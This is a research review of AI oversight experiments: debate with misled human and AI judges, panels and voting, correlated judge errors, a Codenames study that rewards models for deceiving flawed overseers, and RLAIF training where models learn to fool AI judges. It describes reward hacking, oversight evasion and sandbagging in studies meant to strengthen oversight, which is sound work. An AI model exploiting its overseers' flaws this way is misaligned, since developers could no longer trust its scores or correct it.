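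The COVID-19 claims are also a poor test of whether a persona can reproduce a misconception. Real sceptics and mainstream judges answered correctly almost equally often before the sessions, so even perfect imitations of the two groups would differ little in accuracy. A better test would use claims that sceptics reliably get wrong, and check whether AI judges with sceptical personas choose the same wrong answers before reading any arguments.

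## Judges who start with a false belief, alone and in groups

The COVID-19 sceptics misjudged claims barely more often than the other judges, so debate had few misconceptions to correct. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem in their NeurIPS 2026 paper by writing claims that a particular false belief would make plausible. They chose ten scientific and technical developments that most people don't follow closely, such as nuclear fusion, images of black holes and planets around other stars. They analysed the decisions of 507 people and more than 75,000 decisions by AI models. Each person judged at most one debate, whereas the judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* completed 8.8 debates on average and could apply what they learned in one to the next.

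### A false premise behind many false claims

For each topic, the researchers wrote a true and a false general statement, then ten pairs of specific claims. On supersonic aircraft, the false general statement is that nobody has managed to build a plane that flies reliably at or above the speed of sound. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true claim is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, constraining an existing market. The false claim is that the government paid for exploratory research, then changed its priorities after deciding that supersonic passenger travel wasn't viable. People who believe the false general statement will lean towards the false claim, since there would have been nothing to ban. The same belief also favours the wrong answer to a question about an accident in 2000, that the plane was on a test flight rather than a commercial one.

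Participants first chose between the two general statements, then between two specific claims. About half believed the false general statement, and where the sample was uneven, the researchers dropped some responses at random. People's general and specific answers matched 67% of the time, where 50% would mean no connection. As a result, among participants who later read a debate and answered the same question again, those with the false general belief were initially right 28% of the time and the others 65%. The corresponding gap in the COVID-19 experiment was about 3 points.

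The answer key may be unreliable, because the researchers wrote the claims themselves and no subject expert checked them. The American government did fund a supersonic airliner until Congress cut off the money in 1971, two years before the ban. The "false" claim about the 1970s is therefore at least partly true, and a well-informed judge might have picked it.

The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which argued for three rounds in turns of up to 100 words. Each had to argue from the matching general statement. In the supersonic debate, one side therefore named the Concorde, while the other insisted that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist". A debater free to choose its arguments could have described the cancelled American programme without denying that the Concorde flew. The rule kept the two sides from converging on the same position, but it probably also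 made the false side easier to beat.

### People after one debate

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Another 80 people questioned a consultant that argued for either the true or the false claim, and their accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). Consultancy nevertheless raised average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than debate did (58 to 68).

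| Protocol | General belief | People | Right before | Right after | Corrections | Harmful reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | True | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 12.8% | 4.3% |
| Debate | False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 28.9% | 4.4% |
| Consultancy | True | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% | 20.8% | 22.9% |
| Consultancy | False | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% | 18.8% | 21.9% |

None of the changes in accuracy within a single row was significant after correction.

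People in the debate group began 10 points lower than those in the consultancy group, mainly because the misled ones did so badly. A group that starts at 20% has a lot of room to improve. Final accuracy differed by 8.9 points, with a standard error of about 7.6, so the final scores alone don't show that debate is better.

Another 232 people read the same kind of debate and answered again before joining a discussion. With them included, accuracy across all 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, as 58 people switched to the right answer and 25 switched away from it. Chance would very rarely produce such an imbalance. The combined gain is 10 points, compared with the first group's 16, and 10 is probably the better estimate because the first group seems to have started with unusually low accuracy.

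### Learning, or guessing again?

A low score can rise even if nobody learns anything. Suppose a confusing debate leads a share s of the judges to abandon their first answer and toss a coin. A group with accuracy a then ends at

a + s × (0.5 − a)

A group moves towards chance if half its judges toss a coin, so a group at 20% rises to 35% and a group at 62% falls to 56%.

If judges were choosing at random, those who had been right would switch answers as often as those who had been wrong. That is roughly what happened in consultancy, where 44% of the people who had been right switched and 41% of those who had been wrong did, as one would expect when the consultant argued for the wrong claim half the time. Debate favoured the truth, since among the 324 people who read debates, only 16% of those who had been right switched, compared with 35% of those who had been wrong.

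It is much less clear that debate helped people with the false general belief recognise the truth. Their accuracy rose from 28% to 44%, but 28% of those who had been right switched, as did 33% of those who had been wrong. With so few people, this 5-point difference could easily be chance. Among people with the true general belief, the figures were 12% and 38%. So most of the evidence that debate helps people recognise the truth comes from judges who weren't misled.

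Misled people who began with the right answer had probably guessed, and guesses are easy to change, while many who began with the wrong answer had a reason for it. If so, the truthful debater could have been more convincing even though the switching rates were similar. But misled judges still got more than half of the questions wrong after the debate under every protocol that Carro and colleagues tried, and the best result for misled people was 48% correct.

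People's confidence was more informative after a debate than in the detective stories. Of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more, 74% were right, compared with 61% of the whole sample. The paper doesn't split these figures by general belief, so it's unclear whether a misled person's confidence can be trusted.

### Does a correction carry over?

If a debate about the supersonic ban convinces someone that supersonic airliners existed, they should also do better on the question about the accident in 2000. To test this, the researchers gave 89 people a debate about one claim and then asked them about another claim on the same topic. They were right 50.6% of the time on the first question and 58.4% on the second.

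The result is inconclusive. The 95% interval for the second figure runs from 49% to 67%, which includes chance, and the two questions may not have been equally hard. Because 58.4% is almost the same as the 57.6% in the ordinary debate group, the researchers infer that the benefit carries over. But the interval for the difference between those groups runs from −15 to +13 points, which is consistent with the benefit carrying over fully or not at all.

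The results split by belief give another reason to doubt that misled people gave up the false general belief. Misled people went from 31% to 48%, and the others from 73% to 71%. Anyone who had given up the belief should do about as well as someone who never held it, but a gap of 23 points remained. Asking people about the general statement again after the debate would have shown more directly whether they still believed it.

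### AI judges with instructed beliefs

Without any instruction, the five commercial models in the study already picked the right claim 85 to 93% of the time before a debate. The researchers therefore told each judge what to believe and asked it to "respond authentically from this perspective". The table shows how debate changed the judges' accuracy.

| Judge | True belief | False belief |
|---|---|---|
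| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 moved further towards whichever belief they had been given. Claude's two changes could be chance, but GPT-5.2's were clear (p < 0.001 each, uncorrected for multiple tests). Gemini 2.5 Pro moved away from the belief it had been given and improved more than any other misled judge in the table (also p < 0.001, uncorrected). Averaged over both beliefs, only GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly after correction. GPT-4o was the most accurate of the five misled judges after a debate, but it was still wrong 73% of the time.

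The final instructions may explain why the models reacted so differently. Under them, the judge had to rely only on its assigned belief and the debate, not on general knowledge, but could change its mind if the arguments were strong enough. Every debate contained one argument that fitted the assigned belief and one that didn't. The debate therefore gives a model that prioritizes the first instruction a case for the false claim, and gives one that prioritizes the second a reason to drop it. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some of the mixed results may come from models trying to follow conflicting instructions.

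The verdicts of three small open models depended heavily on which argument they read first. With no instructed belief, Gemma-3-4B was right 68% of the time when the true argument came first and 27% when it came second. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 83% and 42%. Averaged over both orders, debate did not significantly improve the accuracy of any of the three.

### Misconception or obedience?

An AI judge instructed to hold a false belief may only pretend to believe it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found strong signs of this in Qwen3-8B, a small model. They put a false fact in its prompt and asked questions that depended on it. When the model's answers went along with the fact, they almost always cited the prompt as the source.

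They also used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal activity partway through its calculations into words. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared far more often when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained no fact. The researchers then trained the model on documents about thousands of other invented facts, with the relevant fact in the prompt each time. After this training, the lens no longer showed the model treating new false facts as false. So a prompt can produce something closer to belief, but apparently only in a model with special training. The judges in the debate experiment had no such training. They were also much larger models, and nobody has examined them in this way.

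Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested what happens when someone argues with such a model. They gave Llama 3.3 70B the most convincing of 20 prompts for each false fact. The model used the false facts in practical tasks, such as writing code for an oven that bakes cakes at the wrong temperature. But when a second model argued against them for four turns, Llama often abandoned them. Versions of Llama trained on thousands of documents stating the same false facts mostly kept them, except when a fact contradicted basic knowledge about the world.

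This makes both kinds of result in the table hard to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have improved because it was given a reason to drop its role, which is easier than correcting a mistake. GPT-5.2 may have declined because a script helped it play its role better. An AI judge with a trained-in belief would be a fairer test of debate and, based on the results of Slocum and colleagues, probably a harder one.

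In the multi-judge experiments, judges were also 4 to 13 points more confident in answers that matched their assigned belief than in answers that didn't, whether or not those answers were right. A misled AI judge was therefore less confident when it was correct than when it was wrong, so a system that relied on its most confident verdicts would mostly select mistakes.

### Voting

The researchers in this study reconstructed the human votes by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and taking each group's majority vote. The share of groups whose majority was right rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were significant (p = 0.028).

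Most of the improvement came from the debate. The same people gained 13 points individually, and people who read a debate ended at 58.6% on average, so voting added only about 4 points to the final score. Weighting votes by confidence raised the number of correct groups from 45 to 47, which is too small a difference to recommend it.

The results also depended heavily on what the members believed:

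| Majority of the group held | Vote | Confidence-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| The true general belief | 66.7% → 83.3% | 72.2% → 86.1% |
| The false general belief | 19.4% → 41.7% | 19.4% → 44.4% |

The overall figure of 62.5% is the average of 83.3% and 41.7%, because the researchers formed equal numbers of each kind of group. If nine in ten groups had a false majority, the same rates would give 45.8%. Voting after a debate worked well here because half the groups started with a mostly true picture.

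*Pre-screening workers to overcome bias amplification in online labour markets* examines how group size affects majority votes when people share a bias. Online workers answered questions, including some about whether a conclusion followed logically when its plausibility suggested the opposite answer. The researchers combined individual answers into majority votes of up to 25 people, and larger groups did worse on these questions. When the researchers used only workers who had done well on a separate test of careful thinking, larger groups did better.

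Weighting answers by confidence does not correct a shared error either. *Subjective Confidence in the Response to Personality Questions* reviews evidence that people give the majority's answer with more confidence than the minority's, even when they have had no contact with one another. If most people share a misconception, weighting by confidence would therefore favor the wrong answer more than counting votes equally would.

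### Discussion among people

After reading a debate and answering again, 127 people joined text chats of two to four participants for 3 to 10 minutes, with a researcher keeping the conversation going. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Another 105 people each discussed the debate with two AI models, one on each side, and their accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%. Neither change in accuracy was significant.

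Discussion can do much better than this. In *Correct Me if I'm Wrong*, people worked on a problem about how emissions must change for the amount of carbon dioxide in the air to stop rising. Groups that discussed it reached the right answer 75% of the time, compared with 38% for people working alone. A likely reason is that one member can demonstrate the answer to the others by working through the quantities. A single person can correct a mistaken majority when everyone can check the argument, which *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion* describes as "truth wins".

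Participants in the debate experiment were not allowed to look anything up, so someone who remembered the Concorde could say so but could not prove it to a stranger in the chat. Prior beliefs can still influence people when they are able to check an argument. Logic puzzles with believable but invalid conclusions can be checked on paper, yet *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* found that working on them in groups reduced the influence of prior beliefs only slightly.

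### Panels of AI judges

The AI panels had three or seven members, who were instructed to hold beliefs that split them 2–1 or 4–3. The majority held a true belief in half of the panels and a false one in the other half. In most of the experiments, all members were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.

Forcing three identical judges to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022). Nearly all of the drop came from panels in which most judges were right beforehand, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. But the researchers counted a panel as wrong if it failed to agree, even though that is less dangerous than agreeing on a falsehood. If most of the 4.1% of panels that failed to agree had a right majority beforehand, this rule explains most of the 5-point drop.

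Judges in the minority faced clear pressure to conform. When the panel had to agree, 54% of them changed their answer, compared with 5% of those in the majority. Without that requirement, the figures were 25% and 8%, and average accuracy hardly changed. *Silent Dissent* (2026) found that AI agents that give in to a majority still represent their original premise internally, so agreement between models may not mean that any of them has been convinced.

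Carro and colleagues also suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive than right ones, though the difference they found was not statistically significant. In three-judge panels without forced agreement, 26% of the minority judges with the true belief gave up a right answer, while 18% of those with the false belief adopted a right answer. The main analysis of this difference, which accounted for the judges' confidence, was also not significant after correction (p = 0.22).

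Expanding the panels from three judges to seven did not significantly improve accuracy under any rule. With simple voting, final accuracy was 53.8% for three judges and 56.3% for seven. The design more or less guaranteed accuracy near 50% at either size, because judges mostly followed their assigned beliefs and half of the panels had a false majority. The result confirms the earlier arithmetic about shared errors, but it doesn't show how well seven judges picked at random from a mostly well-informed population would do.

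### When the members differ

The researchers also built mixed panels from five commercial models and gave each judge a different demographic description. In mixed panels of seven judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). In panels of seven identical judges, accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1%, which was not a significant change. The two changes differed by 8.9 points (p < 0.001). Three-judge panels showed a similar but weaker pattern that was not significant.

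In the mixed panels of seven, the minority was also more likely to move towards the truth. Judges with the false belief adopted the right answer 28% of the time, while judges with the true belief abandoned it 11% of the time. In panels of seven identical judges, the figures were 9% and 17%.

This is encouraging, but it may owe less to diversity than it seems. The mixed panels were already right 61.3% of the time before the debate, compared with 50.5% for the identical ones, because their misled members followed the false belief less closely. Their accuracy also dipped after the debate, so they ended the discussion only 3 points above where they started. The researchers changed the models and the demographic descriptions together, so it's unclear which mattered.

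Using different models doesn't guarantee different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth, using the formula

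k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 gives k votes, and a correlation of 1 gives a single vote. The measured value was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the questions. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Many of the questions were ambiguous, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose. But *SLMJury* (2026) found much the same with small models that checked whether answers were correct. The best of ten three-judge juries beat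 the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points.

Kohli also tried giving the more accurate judges more weight and estimating each judge's typical mistakes. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Human annotators had fewer of their mistakes in common. By the same measure, their votes were equivalent to 5.8 independent votes on these questions and 4.0 to 4.8 on two similar sets.

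## Simulated overseers with built-in flaws

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking*, posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2025, used short computer programs as overseers instead of people or language models. Each flawed program had one known flaw. The project began in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

### The game, the flaws and the protocols

The task is a simplified version of the party game Codenames. Each game has six good words and four bad ones. A language model gives a clue, and a fixed word-similarity model guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue, stopping when it guesses a bad one. The score is the number of good words it guesses before that. A few lines of code can compute the score exactly.

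The overseer also relies on the similarity model, which it can ask only which of two words is closer to the clue. The researchers gave it one of three flaws:

- The lazy overseer skips two of the six good words.
- The negligent overseer skips two of the four bad words, or just one in a weaker version.
- The biased overseer looks at every word but misjudges similarity, halving the figure for two of the bad words.

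Under direct scoring, the overseer works out the score by itself. It finds the bad word closest to the clue, then counts the good words that are closer. In consultancy, the model also lists its targets, the good words it expects the guesser to pick, and the overseer decides whether the guesser would pick them all. This resembles open consultancy because the model argues for its own clue.

In the critiques protocol, a second model, trained alongside the first, makes three objections. In each, it claims that the guesser would pick a certain bad word before a certain target. The overseer only has to decide whether at least one objection is correct. The researchers consider this roughly equivalent to a single-turn debate.

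### One board, worked through

Suppose the clue is "ocean" and the words have these invented similarities to it:

| Good word | Similarity | Bad word | Similarity | Similarity as the biased overseer sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whale | 0.71 | river | 0.55 | 0.275 |
| beach | 0.64 | desert | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| ship | 0.60 | engine | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| salt | 0.42 | bread | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| glass | 0.25 | | | |
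| piano | 0.10 | | | |

The guesser picks "whale", "beach" and "ship" before picking the bad word "river", so the true score is 3. Under direct scoring, a lazy overseer that skips "beach" and "piano" counts 2. A negligent overseer that skips "river" and "desert" ranks "engine" as the closest bad word and counts 5. The biased overseer still ranks "river" as the closest bad word, but at 0.275, so it counts 4.

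If the model lists its targets as "whale", "beach" and "ship", the lazy overseer no longer has to find the good words itself. It compares the three targets with "river" and accepts them, so "beach" is counted. If the model also claims "salt", the lazy overseer sees that "river" is closer and rejects the list. The negligent overseer never looks at "river" and accepts all four targets. The biased overseer also accepts them, because it compares 0.42 with 0.275.

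A critic can then object that the guesser would pick "river" before "salt". The negligent overseer compares 0.55 with 0.42 and rejects the list. The biased overseer instead compares 0.275 with 0.42, so it dismisses the correct objection.

| Overseer | Direct score (true score 3) | Consultancy, false claim of four targets | Same claim with the critic's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
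| Lazy | 2 | Rejects | Rejects |
| Negligent | 5 | Accepts | Rejects |
| Biased | 4 | Accepts | Accepts |

The critic has no better objection, because "river" is the only bad word closer to the clue than "salt". Another round of argument would end in the same faulty comparison. But the biased overseer can still catch larger errors. If the model had also claimed "glass", at 0.25, the objection that "river" comes first would have succeeded.

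### Biases in the final judgment

The researchers use a draft law to explain how this might apply to people. An overseer has to read the draft, predict its effects and decide whether they serve the law's stated goals. AI assistants could do much of the reading and predicting, as the target list and the critic do in the game. The overseer would still have to make the final decision, and might make it badly, for example because they are attached to certain details of the draft.

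The researchers suggest that spreading the work among people with different biases might help. But if people share a bias, the protocol would have to give the model a reason to correct it, which the researchers call "a tall order". They therefore want separate research on how people are biased in their final judgments. Liu and colleagues later ran one such study using detective debates, but left out biases that are hard to induce through text alone, including confirmation bias.

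AI judges can also go wrong when they have all the necessary evidence. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave AI judges tools for checking another system's work, then told them that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict. The false note led every judge to reverse some correct verdicts. In 67 to 75% of these reversals by two Claude models, the judge had investigated much as before and reached the right conclusion, then deferred to the expert. A critic who points out overlooked facts would be little help in these cases, because the judge already has the facts it needs.

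### Paying the model to deceive

A model in ordinary training may simply fail to discover an overseer's flaw, which makes the protocol look safer than it is. The Codenames researchers therefore added a reward for deception:

R = Ro + a(Ro − Rr)

Ro is the flawed overseer's score, Rr is the score from a reference overseer without the flaw, and a is the strength of the incentive to deceive. If the two overseers agree, R equals Ro and the incentive has no effect. An earlier version of the formula lacked this property and worsened training even when the overseer had no flaw.

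On the invented board, the negligent overseer gives "ocean" 5 points and the reference overseer gives it 3. With a = 0.75, the reward is 5 + 0.75 × 2 = 6.5. If the negligent overseer also gives 5 points to a clue that deserves 5 and to a worthless clue, the first earns 5 and the second earns 8.75. When a is zero, all three clues earn 5.

The formula can also be written as (1 + a)Ro − aRr, which shows when the model should give up some of the overseer's approval to lower Rr. At a = 0.375, losing one point of Ro is worthwhile only if Rr falls by more than 1.375/0.375, or about 3.7 points. The model can therefore usually score highest by making the work worse in ways the overseer can't see.

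*Best of n with misaligned reward models for math reasoning* had used a similar mixture to select among finished maths solutions. The selector mostly followed a weak judge's preferences but also favoured solutions that a stronger judge rated badly. The share of correct solutions fell substantially before the weak judge's score dropped.

### What the models learned

All the clue-givers and critics in *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Under direct scoring, with an overseer that skipped just one bad word, an incentive of a = 0.375 cut the true score by about 0.65 points but the overseer's score by only about 0.05, so someone watching the overseer's score would hardly have noticed the drop.

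Consultancy required a stronger flaw and a stronger incentive to produce a clear effect. The researchers saw none until the overseer skipped two bad words. With a = 0.75, the true score then fell by about 0.3 and the overseer's score by about 0.05. The overseer's scores aren't directly comparable between protocols, because in consultancy the researchers recorded the number of targets if the overseer accepted the list and zero if it didn't.

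The full set of runs allows a fairer comparison, with the stronger version of negligence throughout. The researchers tested each trained model on 4,096 random games:

| Protocol | Overseer | True score, a = 0 | True score, a = 0.75 | Overseer's accuracy, a = 0 → 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | No flaw | 3.29 | 3.29 | 100% → 100% |
| Direct scoring | Lazy | 3.06 | 2.71 | 49% → 66% |
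| Direct scoring | Negligent | 2.78 | 1.73 | 43% → 25% |
| Direct scoring | Biased | 2.69 | 1.46 | 41% → 22% |
| Consultancy | No flaw or lazy | 3.11 | 3.11 | 100% → 100% |
| Consultancy | Negligent | 2.70 | 2.35 | 71% → 67% |
| Consultancy | Biased | 2.76 | 2.38 | 71% → 65% |
| Critiques | No flaw, lazy or negligent | 2.95 | 2.87 | 91% → 91% |
| Critiques | Biased | 2.60 | 2.40 | 72% → 65% |

Under direct scoring, laziness did less harm than negligence or bias. A lazy overseer underrates the model, which wastes some good clues but doesn't hide bad ones. The incentive to deceive made the lazy overseer more accurate, because the model's true score dropped towards the overseer's low estimate. Once the model had an incentive to deceive the negligent overseer, that overseer gave an average of 4.00 points to clues worth 1.73.

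With the negligent overseer, an incentive of a = 0.75 cut the true score by 1.05 points under direct scoring but by only 0.35 under consultancy. The researchers also replaced the trained model with a simple search that drew several random clues and chose the one with the highest reward. Consultancy gave no protection against this search. When it drew eight clues, its true score with the negligent overseer fell from 2.16 to 1.12 under direct scoring and to 1.09 under consultancy. The trained models may therefore have done less damage under consultancy mainly because they hadn't learned to exploit the flaw well, rather than because consultancy makes an unrepaired flaw harder to exploit. The researchers accept that longer training might have produced a larger effect.

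The researchers don't know why the search exploited flaws more than the trained models did, but they suspect it found clues whose scores reflected quirks of the similarity model. A search over finished clues is also a poor imitation of training.

### When the critic misses

Critiques make negligence irrelevant, but the overseer still depends on the critic to find the right objection. The clue-givers in this protocol learned to list either all six good words or none, which makes it possible to estimate how often the overseer accepted a false claim. Without the incentive to deceive, it accepted an average of 0.78 targets per game, so it must have accepted a six-word list in about 13% of games. The reference overseer, which checked every list in full, averaged 0.24, or about 4% of games. Roughly two thirds of the lists that the overseer accepted were therefore wrong. The biased overseer averaged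 1.90, compared with 0.22 for the reference overseer, so nearly nine in ten of the lists it accepted were wrong.

The clues were still fairly good, with true scores of 2.95 and 2.60. The overseer's judgment of the model had deteriorated much more than the model's work. The researchers consider this kind of gap the main danger, because a developer who knows that a model is bad can decline to use it.

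The preference for extreme lists also shows how much the results depend on how verdicts are converted into rewards. At first, the researchers gave an accepted list one point per target and a rejected list nothing. A model sure of two targets and 60% sure of a third would have an expected reward of 2 points for listing two and 1.8 for listing three. The trained models became so cautious that they listed just one target. The researchers switched to a reward that grew exponentially with the number of targets, and adjusted the growth rate during training.

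### How much a word game can show

Because the researchers wrote the flaws themselves, they could test every protocol against every flaw. Such broad testing is unusual. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers and found that researchers had tested most remedies against only one kind of error. Codenames also makes the work of oversight easy to count. An overseer without flaws made an average of 8.96 comparisons per clue under direct scoring, 4.52 in consultancy and 2.25 with critiques. Critiques should save more comparisons on larger boards, since the overseer checks only the objections. However, training the critic roughly doubled the computation needed for each step compared with consultancy.

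The researchers say the match between protocols and flaws is "completely determined by the code", so it is not an experimental finding. A program that never uses its faulty step behaves exactly like one without the fault, and they confirmed this by checking that the first steps of training were identical. The experiment could only measure how far models would exploit the flaws that remained. Each set of conditions seems to have had only one full training run, so small differences, such as 2.70 against 2.76, may be due to chance in training.

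People's flaws are harder to separate than those of simulated overseers. A lazy person might not check the listed targets either, and the gpt-oss judge in Elasky and colleagues' experiment approved a faulty program after misreading a correct criticism. Llama 2 is also a 2023 model, and the researchers thought its training had not fully converged. As Chandna and colleagues found with the short-story questions, such results may not hold with a different model and prompts. A newer model might exploit the Codenames flaws more skilfully, or find good clues so easily that it had less reason to exploit them.

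A programmed flaw is also useful for testing remedies. Egashira and colleagues replaced their flawed arithmetic checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect checker on every tenth training step mostly fixed the cases where accuracy had stalled, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. The models usually kept the behaviour that fooled the flawed checker and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The Codenames researchers also had a perfect overseer, but in their flawed-overseer runs they used it only to reward deception.

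### Objections in the comments

One commenter on the post pointed out that a critique in this game can never be too persuasive, because the strongest possible objection is the bad word closest to the clue, which also determines the true score. Real critics, however, can raise compelling objections to correct answers. The commenter suggested adding neutral words to the board, so that a critic could make an overseer with limited time too pessimistic.

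One of the researchers replied that the biased overseer might already cover this, since it would accept a false objection if it overestimated a bad word's similarity. But the biased overseer they built only underestimates the similarity of bad words, so the experiment didn't test that case. The experiment also gave only the clue-giver, not the critics, an incentive to deceive.

The commenter also wanted a test for sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. Such a model would try to do as badly as possible while keeping the overseer's score above a set minimum. The researcher was interested but wondered whether detecting sandbagging would require an example of the same model doing better.

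The Codenames critics could only name a pair of words, so they could not use rhetoric. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) calls judge hacking "the default outcome" when debaters write freely for a real AI judge, unless developers restrict the debaters.

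## Models trained against an AI judge with predictable errors

Researchers wrote flaws into the overseers in the Codenames game. An AI judge's flaws are unintended, but a model in training can exploit them just as well if they are predictable. This matters for reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which works like RLHF but uses a language model's verdicts instead of human ratings.

### A lower threshold for acceptance

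One such flaw is a tendency to accept wrong answers that come with a plausible explanation. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* tested judges that had to check each answer against an image. On average, they rejected 42.4% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation and 29.7% when they saw a plain one. But explanations also reduced the share of right answers they rejected, from 23.3% to 12.6%.

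Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgments, separates two possible causes. A judge's discriminability is its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Its threshold is how good an answer must seem before the judge accepts it. If W is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and R is the share of right answers that it rejects, then

discriminability = z(W) − z(R)

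threshold = ½ × (z(W) + z(R))

where z converts a share into the matching point on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and smaller shares become negative numbers. With the averages above, discriminability goes from 0.54 to 0.61 and the threshold from −0.46 to −0.84. The researchers did the calculation for each judge separately and found much the same. The threshold dropped by 0.39 on average, with no clear change in discriminability. Explanations made the judges readier to say yes, but no worse at telling right from wrong. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points.

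Persuasive explanations misled the judges no more than plain justifications did, and the more rhetorical of the 41 techniques tested misled them no more than the others. Explanations seemed to mislead judges by supporting the particular answer. Generic filler made judges slightly stricter, and an explanation borrowed from another question made them much stricter. Knowing the answer only partly protected judges. On a set of easy questions that the judges themselves answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive explanations still cut their rejection rate for wrong answers from 84% to 77%. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, although Luna was misled on a second set of questions.

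A model rewarded by a typical judge from this group would learn to attach a plausible explanation to every answer. On average, the judges accepted 70% of wrong answers with a plain explanation, compared with 77% of right answers without one. They accepted 87% of right answers with an explanation, so training would still favour right answers. But explaining a wrong answer well may be much easier than finding the right one.

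### A note from an expert

A judge's threshold can also move in the other direction. In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, judges reversed up to 40% of their correct verdicts when given a false note about an expert's verdict, depending on the judge and the task. In one case, an AI agent had copied 200 customer records into a database. The judge queried the database and confirmed that all 200 were there, but still failed the agent's work because of the note that an expert had failed it.

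A note asserting that the work contained specific errors had a much larger effect than one asking the judge to check for them, and the effect grew with the claimed expertise and certainty of the source. Even a note from a reviewer who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about one correct verdict in ten. For one judge, a one-line warning not to defer to earlier reviews cut the share of correct verdicts reversed from 18% to 5%, but it also cut the share of wrong verdicts corrected from 30% to 12%.

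On four of the five sets of tasks, false reports of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false reports of success did. If the same holds in debates, a critic who confidently calls a solution wrong may have an easier job than the model defending it.

### Training on a model's own verdicts

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) examined what happens when training rewards a judge's mistakes. A small Qwen3 model answered school maths problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and then trained on those verdicts. The answer format deliberately kept its accuracy low by leaving it little room to reason. Training raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's approval did not become inflated in this way.

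The wrong answers also fooled judges from other companies. A panel of three models, which accepted an answer only if all three did, accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training, up from 44% before. The tendency of AI judges to make the same mistakes, which Kohli had found, explains only a small part of the 55%. Individually, the three judges accepted 57%, 91% and 92% of the wrong answers, so all three would have accepted about 47% even if their errors were independent.

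The most effective remedy was to make the judge commit to its own answer before it used the proposed one. This cut the false positive rate from 72% to about 1%. With this remedy, the judge accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, and it could solve about 93% of the problems that the trained model had got wrong. The remedy would therefore be much weaker on problems that the judge can't solve, where oversight is hardest.

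The damage also depends on how often the trained model is wrong, because the judge's approval rate can exceed the model's accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers. When Zhou let the model reason at length, it was right about 84% of the time, and approval exceeded accuracy by only 9 points. But a developer who sees only a 94% approval rate can't tell whether the model is right 94% or 20% of the time.

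### Adding a critic to training

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested debate as a remedy in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge stayed fixed during training, so the model could exploit the same flaws throughout. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems by itself. The model being trained started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

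In the baseline, a proposer wrote a solution, and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, a critic argued against the solution before the judge decided. The same model learned both roles. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. If six of the eight votes favored the proposer, its reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

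This split gives the critic a reason to look for errors, but it also rewards any false objection that the judge believes. The critic's instructions made little difference. One version told it to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded anything and behaved just like a critic instructed to attack.

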